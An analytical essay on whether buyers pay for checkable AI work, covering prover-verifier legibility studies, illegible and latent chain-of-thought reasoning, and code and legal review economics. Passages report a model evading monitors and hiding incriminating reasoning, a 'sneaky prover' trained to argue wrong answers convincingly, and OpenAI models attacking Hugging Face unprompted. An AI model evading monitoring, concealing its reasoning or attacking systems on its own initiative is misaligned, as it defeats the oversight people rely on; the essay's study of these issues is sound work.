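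About 16,000 judgments from 75 people tested whether solutions that were legible to a small model were also legible to people. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This matters commercially because a small verifier is much cheaper than a panel of human testers.

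The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using $50 cans that each cover 400 square feet. The solution is neatly laid out but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raises the number of cans needed from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. People also seemed to get worse at judging these solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

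### What the legibility tax means for a buyer

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

A loss of accuracy that large would put off many buyers. Suppose a wrong answer costs the buyer $100, and only the legible model's answers can be checked, at $4 each. The more accurate model's mistakes cost the buyer an average of $20 per answer. The legible model's mistakes would cost $40 without checking, so the buyer has to catch more than 60% of them for the legible model to be cheaper.

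Once models are very accurate, even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of readable reasoning. If the model with readable reasoning were 96% accurate and a competitor were 98% accurate, the competitor's mistakes would cost an average of $2 per answer, half the price of a check.

Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check may reduce its accuracy less than Kirchner and colleagues' results indicate, because their model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to write the explanation.

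### Can a second model do the explaining?

In February 2026, Kim and Lee used small, old open models to train a solver for accuracy alone. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, argued for a wrong one, and the verifier learned to tell its rewrites from the honest ones.

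The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game was right on only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it only means that the answers match, so the translation can still present a completely different argument from the one that produced the answer.

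The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the comparison probably exaggerates the gain because the model in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its poor score. They didn't test the translations on people, and report only that the text generally became shorter and better organised.

When the solver is wrong, as it was 43% of the time, the translator must still keep the wrong answer and try to convince the verifier, as the sneaky translator does. A buyer is protected only if the verifier has become good enough to reject such arguments, and an ordinary user may be easier to fool than the verifier.

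The method avoids the loss of accuracy but takes more computing and time. A 400-token explanation adds less than 7% to the output if the solver writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, but more than doubles it if the solver writes only 300. The translator also has to read the solver's work. But AI companies already pay for a second model to summarise reasoning, so many could probably afford a translator for difficult questions.

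If translating unreadable reasoning into readable text works, customers could get accurate answers that they can check. That would remove much of the trade-off between accuracy and checkability for buyers, but also one of the few commercial reasons to keep the raw reasoning readable.

### Clear answers after garbled reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested how readable the raw reasoning of 14 models was. The least readable reasoning came from R1, the Chinese model QwQ, and R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that hadn't learned from readable examples. All three still gave coherent final answers. The Claude models' reasoning was notably more readable.

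Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to produce less readable reasoning, and readability fell further on harder questions. When Jose cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible part had been useful. If these results hold, customers who bought larger models and gave them harder work would get less readable reasoning.

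The result for R1 depended on which company ran the model. Anyone can host R1, and Jose had used a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with another host, Novita. Both runs used 100 difficult science questions, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

| R1's results | Hosted by Targon | Hosted by Novita |
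|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more for illegibility | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly right. On the questions where Targon's version of R1 had been most illegible, it was wrong 78% of the time, while Novita's was wrong 48% of the time. Targon was probably running R1 badly, which would explain the garbled text. In this case, a customer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the host with the more readable reasoning.

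Jose accepted most of this criticism and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But he pointed out that garbled reasoning can help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help more. The experiment with shortened reasoning supports that possibility. Nostalgebraist doubts that the garbled text helped at all but didn't test whether it did.

### Is garbled reasoning a local accident?

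The essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that most reasoning that looks garbled is human shorthand. It examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised both long reasoning and mixed languages. On long puzzles about the order of events, the model gradually drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names of animals. In the essay's examples, these abbreviations use more tokens than the full words. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the words written out. The model therefore seems to be imitating people's hurried notes rather than inventing a more efficient language in response to the length penalty, and someone used to such notes could probably follow it.

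OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain this way. Its reasoning included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the comments on the essay, nostalgebraist argues that other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, have shown nothing comparable, so the cause was probably particular to OpenAI's training. The essay's author adds that strange language that wastes tokens should disappear over time because companies have a financial reason to remove it.

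A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning disagreed. Some words were far more common in it than in ordinary web text, with "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more common, and they appeared even more often in science questions than in safety tests. The extreme repetition seems to have come from later safety training, but the meanings of words had already drifted while OpenAI was training the model to solve problems. The problem hasn't clearly gone away in newer models. Another commenter cites a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, up from 0.016% for GPT-5.

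The same researcher also doubts that readable models show how readable reasoning is by default, because their developers may have trained it to be readable. DeepSeek trained R1 this way after R1-Zero's reasoning proved hard to follow. Anthropic used to train Claude's reasoning directly. It says it stopped with Claude 4.5, but the newer models still learned from examples of the older models' reasoning. That training may therefore explain why Claude's reasoning is exceptionally readable.

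Nostalgebraist replies that a theory would fit any evidence if it explained every readable model by training that nobody can see. The objection is fair, but the evidence on the other side has the same gap, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model. It seems clear that training for right answers can make reasoning harder to read, and that a developer's other choices can limit this effect. Customers who see only the answers have no influence on those choices.

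### Are more accurate models harder to follow?

Roytburg and colleagues measured the legibility of reasoning by how much it helped a weaker AI model. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, showed the weaker model the first 2%, then 4%, and so on up to all of it, and recorded how often the model could then solve the problem. They call the average success rate transfer utility. For example, if the weaker model succeeded 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the text, the score on those four points would be 52.5%. Reasoning that skips steps scores badly because the weaker model can't fill them in.

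Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility, which measures how well weaker models can follow a model's reasoning. Overall, they report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training makes strong models hard for weaker ones to follow.

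The models' overall rankings support that conclusion less strongly. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 shared third place for accuracy and came first and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17, and it becomes slightly positive without OpenAI's two models. The pattern may therefore come more from how OpenAI trained those two models than from accuracy in general.

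The link with length is stronger. Longer reasoning was generally more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per problem and ranked seventh for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. At the same price per token, OpenReasoning-32B's reasoning would cost more than eight times as much. A buyer trying to cut the bill would therefore tend to choose reasoning that is less helpful to a weaker model.

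People wouldn't necessarily find that reasoning harder to read. Roytburg and colleagues tested no human readers, and in the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people found short summaries of R1's reasoning clearer than the long original. A small model can process thousands of repetitive tokens that would bore a person, so a format that suits an AI checker may not suit a customer.

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether reasoning was right. On mathematics, the weak models judged more accurately when the reasoning came from models with high transfer utility. One measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad solutions a checker catches with how often its warnings are correct. When a larger model had planted the errors, the weak checkers averaged 0.901 on R1's reasoning and 0.832 on gpt-oss-120b's. On the two models' own errors, the averages were 0.846 and 0.470.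 This second comparison is less exact because the two models made different mistakes, but it is closer to what a buyer would face. On science questions, transfer utility made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the weak models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

The paper's test of reward models is the most relevant to training. Two general reward models gave slightly lower scores to reasoning with higher transfer utility, with correlations of about −0.26 and −0.30. When Roytburg and colleagues compared only problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlations shrank to about −0.08 and −0.09. Scores from a third reward model, which rates each step of mathematical reasoning, were also almost unrelated to transfer utility. Training with any of these reward models would do little to make reasoning easier to follow. But the researchers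 didn't train a model on the scores, and developers could add legibility to the reward.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

All these studies are about reasoning that a model writes down. A more radical way to save tokens is latent reasoning, in which the model does some or all of its reasoning with its internal numbers instead of writing it out.

An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed series of calculations, called layers, and then produces one token. A hard problem needs more steps than the layers allow, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a difficult maths problem. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits of information, while the internal state it comes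 from contains thousands of numbers.

The most extreme designs feed that internal state straight back into the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cites COCONUT, a research method from Meta, as an example. A model that took 1,000 such steps without producing a word could do 1,000 times as much sequential reasoning as one pass through the model allows.

A looped transformer is a milder version. It runs some of its layers several times before producing each token, so 60 layers used twice give about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. If computing makes up half the price of an answer, halving the computing would let a company cut its price by a quarter and earn the same profit per answer. Customers would notice the lower price, but those who never see the raw reasoning wouldn't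 notice that there was less of it. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy.

At least one leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now uses a limited form of this. Released in September 2026, it has loops in part of its design. It still writes out its reasoning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the loops to keep this reasoning legible. As far as is known, all leading models still write out at least some of their reasoning.

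People disagree about how much looping matters. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka considers the alarm overblown, since looping only means using the same layers again. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it works much like a 44-layer model. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees that Astra's hidden reasoning is limited and probably not much deeper than that of existing models, but calls the design a step towards more opaque reasoning. A comment on the post points out that adding layers to an ordinary model makes all of its training slower and more expensive, whereas a developer can train a looped model with few loops and add more afterwards with little or no extra training. A company under price pressure could therefore increase hidden reasoning quite cheaply.

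Astra is harder to monitor than the model before it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the new design may have contributed significantly.

Models may write down less of their reasoning as they improve, even if their design doesn't change. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models which are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Pachocki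 and colleagues therefore expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. If they are right, customers push developers towards harder-to-monitor models simply by paying for more capable ones.

### Why developers still want readable reasoning

Developers have strong reasons of their own to keep reasoning readable. When a model fails, its reasoning can show whether it misread the question, lacked a fact or made an arithmetic mistake, and each needs a different fix. Readable reasoning is also useful for training the next model. Models learn to reason in words partly because people have written so many explanations, and no comparable collection of wordless reasoning exists.

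The need to monitor models may be the strongest commercial reason to keep their reasoning readable. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and says this takes significant computing power. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, a company that pays for such monitoring gets less value from it.

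Keeping reasoning readable could also raise costs. Pachocki mentioned to reporters the option of getting models to write down more of their reasoning, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The extra tokens would make answers slower and more expensive, and customers who never see them would have little reason to pay for them.

Training the raw reasoning directly is risky. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model's written reasoning had reduced what the model disclosed more than it changed what it did. Rewarding clarity might be safer than penalising bad behaviour, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that any such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Using a translator or a summary avoids that risk.

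A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable has to compete with companies that don't. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Redwood Research has proposed a measure that such a standard could use, the number of steps a model can take in sequence without writing anything readable. Developers can estimate it before training begins. If companies published it, customers who run AI agents could compare models on it, as buyers now compare prices and test scores.

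## When do buyers pay for work they can check?

Few buyers want to read a model's reasoning for its own sake. They want correct work, and there are often easier ways to check it. How much they will pay for evidence that the work is correct depends mainly on whether they can easily test the result and whether they bear the losses from an error. Buyers with an easy test can ignore the reasoning, and buyers who don't bear the losses have little reason to test anything. Demand for work whose reasoning can be checked should be strongest among buyers who have no easy test and would lose a lot from a mistake.

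### Six markets in one grid

| | The buyer bears most of the cost of an error | Other people bear much of it |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is cheap to test** | Code for a company's own product, formal mathematics | Code sent to someone else's project |
| **The result is costly to test** | Legal research, investing, personal advice | Medicine, lending |

A company that uses AI to write its own software can run the program within minutes, and it loses customers if the program crashes. In formal mathematics, a computer checks the proof, and a mathematician who relies on a false result wastes months of work. Coding also appears in the right-hand column because many people send AI-written code to projects run by others. These contributors can run the same tests, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, are responsible for the code afterwards.

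Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports an argument takes a lawyer's time, and a court may not settle the question for years. Bad research can get the lawyer penalized and lose the client's case. Investors also bear their own losses, but an investment's return is a poor test of the advice behind it, because luck also affects whether the investment makes money.

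In medicine, the hospital buys the software, but the patient suffers from its mistakes. Patients also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the advice. Malpractice claims can make the hospital pay for some of the harm, but only when somebody discovers the mistake and can prove it. A bank loses money when it lends to someone who doesn't repay, but when it turns away someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm and the bank never learns of its error.

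Personal advice is the hardest use to place in the grid. The taxpayer who claimed 1,440 crowns will pay for the mistake if the tax office finds it, so this advice belongs in the same box as legal research. But a lawyer has an opponent who looks for mistakes, while usually nobody checks what a chatbot tells someone about their taxes or their marriage. Many of these mistakes go unnoticed, so ordinary users demand less legibility than the grid predicts.

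### Will checking become the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the ability to check it will limit how much of that work is useful. Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of having AI do it is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the company's private knowledge. The cost of having a person check it is

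c_H = w × t / S,

where t is how long the world takes to reveal whether the work was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the price of the checker's time. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged.

Experience makes checking faster, but experts charge more. Suppose a novice who earns $40 an hour needs 8 hours to check a piece of work, and an expert who earns $120 needs 2. The novice costs the company $320 and the expert $240. If demand for checkers pushes the expert's rate to $200, the expert costs $400, and the company would spend less by hiring the novice.

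AI takes over a task when the cost of using it, c_A, is below the human wage. People check the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is below B, the most the company will spend on checking. Suppose that out of ten tasks, AI can do eight for less than the human wage, the company can afford to have people check five, and four tasks are in both groups. Those four are safe to automate. Another four are in what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone, where the company can use AI to do the work but can't afford to check it. People keep doing the remaining two, one of which the company could afford to check.

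The paper measures the danger as the number of tasks AI can do minus the number people can afford to check, which here is three out of ten. That understates the problem, because there are four tasks that AI can do but people can't afford to check. The difference is only three because there is also one task that people can afford to check but AI can't do.

Competition pushes companies to use AI in the risky zone anyway. Liability counteracts this, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' model. Without liability, Catalini and colleagues expect companies to spend the bare minimum on checking. They also find that companies check less as their AI becomes better behaved, just as individual users have less reason to check a more accurate chatbot.

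The argument helps explain why evidence could become more valuable while AI gets cheaper, but it relies heavily on two assumptions. First, the formula for the cost of checking leaves out computing power, so better AI can't directly make checking cheaper. The paper does discuss tools that could help people check more, but the widening gap follows partly from leaving them out of the formula. Second, the model treats unchecked AI work as contributing nothing to output. In reality, an unchecked answer that is right 98% of the time can be well worth having if a mistake does little harm.

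Catalini and colleagues point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they say users can check in seconds. That is true of pictures and often of code, but a user can read a chatbot's tax answer in seconds without checking it. Chatbots could equally be popular because they write fluently.

### Cheap and costly checks within the same field

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, also sorts work by how hard it is to check. The easy checks include whether a sudoku solution is valid, whether a formal proof is sound and whether code passes a particular test. The hard ones include whether a proof written for human readers is sound and whether code does everything its specification requires. Mathematics and programming are on both lists, so a buyer can find one claim about a piece of work easy to check and another claim about the same work very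 hard to check.

In a simple model of persuasive fluency, Cunningham supposes that readers see only

s = q + p,

where q is quality and p is polish. Before AI, polish was a useful clue, since people who wrote carefully usually also thought carefully. If AI gives every document the same high polish, the clue disappears, and readers rely more on the author's reputation. If AI instead makes quality itself cheaper to check, reputation matters less.

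Cunningham expects the second effect to spread and predicts that documents will come with a checklist filled in by several AI models. The checklist would cover things like whether the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. A legal memo could come with confirmation that its citations are accurate, and a tax return with a check against each rule.

Catalini and colleagues are much more sceptical about using AI to check AI, because models may share the same blind spots. The disagreement is largely about how independent the models' mistakes are. Suppose 5% of documents contain a serious error, and each of three AI checkers misses 20% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.04% of documents contain an error that all three miss. If they all miss the same errors, the figure is 1%, the same as with a single checker. Hou and colleagues' study gives some reason for caution,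 since none of its four AI judges could open the sources they were judging.

### Buying the result without the reasoning

Buyers who can test a result may gain very little from being able to check the reasoning behind it. For example, a programmer can ask a model for a function that sorts a list, then test it on a thousand lists without ever reading the model's reasoning.

Formal proofs take checking furthest. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, and rejects any proof with a gap. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI model found the proof, and whether the model's reasoning was clear, garbled or hidden.

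The buyer still has to read the theorem's statement. Someone who wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might write "odd numbers" instead of "primes" by mistake, and Lean would accept a correct proof of that much easier statement. The buyer can skip a proof of several thousand lines, but has to understand a statement of perhaps ten lines and its definitions, and check that the proof doesn't rest on unproved assumptions.

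Cheap tests also make it worth generating many attempts. Suppose each AI-written solution costs almost nothing, has a 10% chance of working and is worth $100 if it does. The buyer tests them one at a time until one works. If a test costs $5, having up to ten attempts to test is worth about $33 on average after paying for the tests, compared with $5 for a single attempt. If a test costs $9, up to ten attempts are worth only $6.50. If a test costs more than $10, the buyer is better off not testing any. Cunningham makes the same point with a more general model, in which cheap generation and cheap checking each make the other more valuable.

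This suits the way companies now train models. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes models trained on human judgments, which mostly share what experts already know, from models trained against the real world, which can discover new things. Using billions of tokens on one problem may be worthwhile if many people can use the discovery. No customer could read that much reasoning, so they have to judge the discovery by whether it works.

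OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that licensing and "outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery. This is a seller's expectation and isn't evidence of what buyers have agreed to pay. But if payment depends on a measurable result, both sides have to agree on a test, and the buyer has less need to understand the model's reasoning.

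### What the tests leave out

Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. If a model misreads the tax rule and writes both the program and its test from that reading, the test's expected answer will be 1,440 crowns and the program will pass.

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around this problem. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code, and that the question now is whether a project's maintainer would accept it. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, basing them on projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task.

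Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. One group of its grading criteria covers thoroughness, meaning things that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, a user may report a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program. A model that fixes only the reported bug has done what the user asked and would pass a test for it, but the program is still faulty. Maintainers also want changes that reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and include tests that would catch real bugs.

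A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution's score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These are average scores, not the share of solutions that maintainers would accept.

The stricter standard also changes which model looks like good value. On the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 43.9%, about 80% of the leader Opus 5.5's 54.6%. On version 2.0, DeepSeek scored 19.3%, about 42% of the leader's score. A buyer with only simple tests would see a small difference between the two models and might choose the cheaper one.

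Human approval isn't a perfect test either. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the accepted code, and that an AI agent found a security flaw in one accepted change, which a person then confirmed. This is some evidence for Cunningham's view that AI can make checking cheaper, though Cognition has an interest in showing that AI agents are useful.

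Maintainers want code that is legible in the sense that people can understand and change it later. But they read the code, its tests and its description, which are parts of the final answer. They may care a great deal about these and have no interest in the model's raw reasoning.

### Who pays for the review?

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which others can review before the changes become part of the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries about how they treat changes written by people and by AI. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes.

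| Reviewers who said they would | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause if it was unclear who was responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, which fits the argument that they want more than passing tests when tests are easy to pass. Some said they would rewrite part of the code themselves to check difficult logic, which uses up much of the time the AI saved.

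*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also draws on the same survey and separates correctness from reviewability. A correct change can still be hard to review if it is very large or nobody explains its purpose. The reviewers didn't reject changes just because AI wrote them, but they wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility.

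The contributor chooses the AI, but the reviewer spends the time making up for any missing evidence. If an agent writes a change for $1 and a maintainer spends half an hour worth $40 reviewing it, the total cost is $41. A $3 agent whose work takes only ten minutes to review would reduce the total to about $16, but the contributor has no financial reason to choose it.

Maintainers can shift some of this burden back to contributors by setting rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects they examined on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. These rules show real demand for accountability, because contributors who ignore them risk rejection, but nearly 90%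 of the projects had no such policy.

### Do reviewers do what they say?

Records of actual reviews suggest less demand for checking than the survey does. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%.

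A comparison within the same projects makes people look less careless about AI in particular than those figures do. The table uses the paper's counts for projects that had both kinds of change.

| | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people reviewed it | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Review comments by people, per change | 0.43 | 0.74 |

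People took part about equally often, but they left fewer review comments on the agents' changes. About a quarter of their comments on those changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error. The "review comments" in the table also include short remarks like "thanks", so there was even less close criticism than the table shows. But someone can read a change carefully and accept it without commenting, and the records would miss that.

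Other evidence suggests that AI-generated code takes slightly more work to review. A study by Zhong and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, covered 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. That increase is noticeable, but much smaller than the change in attitudes in the survey would suggest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take more effort to review, even when they use the same dataset. Their results depend on which agents and projects they include.

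An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that buyers reward legibility. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code, and varied both its complexity and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues, the label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This is the opposite of what we would expect if buyers became more suspicious of work they found hard to follow. A company whose AI writes complicated code might therefore face less resistance from reviewers, at least until the code fails.

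Good explanations may make reviewers more likely to accept a code change, but the evidence is weak. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found an association between how agents describe their changes and how reviewers respond. That may be because better descriptions accompany easier changes or better code, and maintainers also accepted some changes with poorly structured descriptions.

### What court penalties show about legal research

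Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check AI-written work, since courts hold them responsible for what they file. In June 2026, a lawyer who had used citations invented by AI had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) says this is the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

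American courts have imposed a range of penalties on lawyers for AI errors in their filings. A Delaware judge found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI inventions in one attorney's filings (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). AI also invents things other than cases. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who had used it (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

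Suppose looking up every citation in a brief takes an hour worth $300. A penalty of $31,150 then makes the search worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the brief contains an invented case and the court punishes the lawyer for it. With a $3,000 penalty, the chance must exceed 10%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case adds to the loss, so careful lawyers should check even when the likely fine is small.

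These lawyers didn't check whether the cases they cited existed, although that is one of the easiest checks in any profession. High stakes evidently aren't enough to make everyone careful. But these incidents are a poor guide to how most lawyers behave or how often legal AI tools make mistakes, because courts punish only the errors that somebody catches, and the reports leave out lawyers who checked and removed an invented case.

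Errors in a court filing are much easier to catch than a chatbot user's wrong tax figure, because opposing lawyers have the skill and a reason to check, and are sometimes paid for it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. A lawyer choosing research software therefore has to consider what opposing lawyers will find.

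A link to each case is valuable to that lawyer because it makes checking that the case exists almost effortless, but it doesn't show that the case supports the argument. As invented cases become rarer, more of the remaining errors will be real cases that the AI has misread, which take much longer to find. Software that also shows the relevant passage would help more than a link alone.

### Would people choose data they can inspect?

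In a small study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared convenient AI answers with data that users can inspect. They gave 20 people realistic but invented data about a factory. Each person used both a chatbot based on GPT-4o and an ordinary dashboard with charts and tables to find information and make decisions, such as choosing the best machines for an urgent order.

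| | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated as more useful | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Would choose when speed matters | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Would choose when they need a direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Would choose when they need confidence | 0 | 18 | 2 |

One participant said that seeing the raw data made them more confident in it. Others asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changed. The results suggest that someone can prefer a chatbot for most work and still want data they can inspect when they have to be sure.

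But when the researchers asked separately about confidence in each system, participants split evenly, with eight choosing each and four choosing both. The unanimous preference for the dashboard may depend on how the researchers asked the question. The participants were mostly computer science students standing in for industrial managers, and they had no money at stake. One of the researchers also holds a senior position at Zerynth, the company that makes the dashboard. The study is a reason to investigate whether real managers want data they can inspect, but we can't infer from it what they would pay.

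The clearest evidence would come from a company that sold the same AI service with and without an audit trail, a record of the sources and steps behind each result. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 reports a month, and an employee paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each one, or six with the audit trail. If the buyer already checks every report, the audit trail saves $4 per report, or $40,000 a month, and the buyer should be willing to pay up to that amount. A buyer who checks nothing saves no time and would pay only if the audit trail made checking worthwhile for the first time. We can't tell which kind of buyer a seller has from its claim that customers value transparency.

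### Paying the seller to carry the risk

Some buyers may prefer a guarantee to an explanation. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will compete by promising to compensate customers when the companies' agents fail. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and expects the companies that understand the risks to make the profits.

A guarantee that compensates customers for mistakes could reduce their demand for legible work but increase the seller's. Suppose 2% of an AI agent's results are wrong and each mistake costs $500, so the seller expects to pay $10 in compensation per result. If the seller can catch 80% of the mistakes by checking each result for $4, its total cost falls to $6, including $2 in remaining compensation. If more legible work cuts the cost of the same check to $2, the total falls to $4. The seller saves $2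 per result even if the customer never reads the work.

Sellers that have to pay for mistakes would be a much more reliable source of demand than customers who like to see a model think, because those sellers have a direct interest in finding the mistakes. They would favour whatever evidence makes checking cheapest, perhaps a set of tests or a source document. The raw reasoning would be useful to them only if it helped to catch more errors.

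A guarantee works best when both sides can recognise a mistake. Even then, it can't protect a lawyer from professional discipline or restore a patient's health, so buyers in law and medicine will still need their own evidence.

### When the law requires an explanation

Some laws create demand for explanations that buyers might not otherwise pay for. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. A bank that uses AI to make these decisions therefore needs an explanation for each refusal as well as an accurate prediction of who will repay. The explanation has to give the actual reasons for the decision, or it will mislead the applicant.

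American medical law rewards checkable reasoning more directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can see the basis for its advice and judge it without relying mainly on the software. The exemption can save a company a lot of time and money, so the company has a reason to show that basis even if hospitals wouldn't pay extra to see it.

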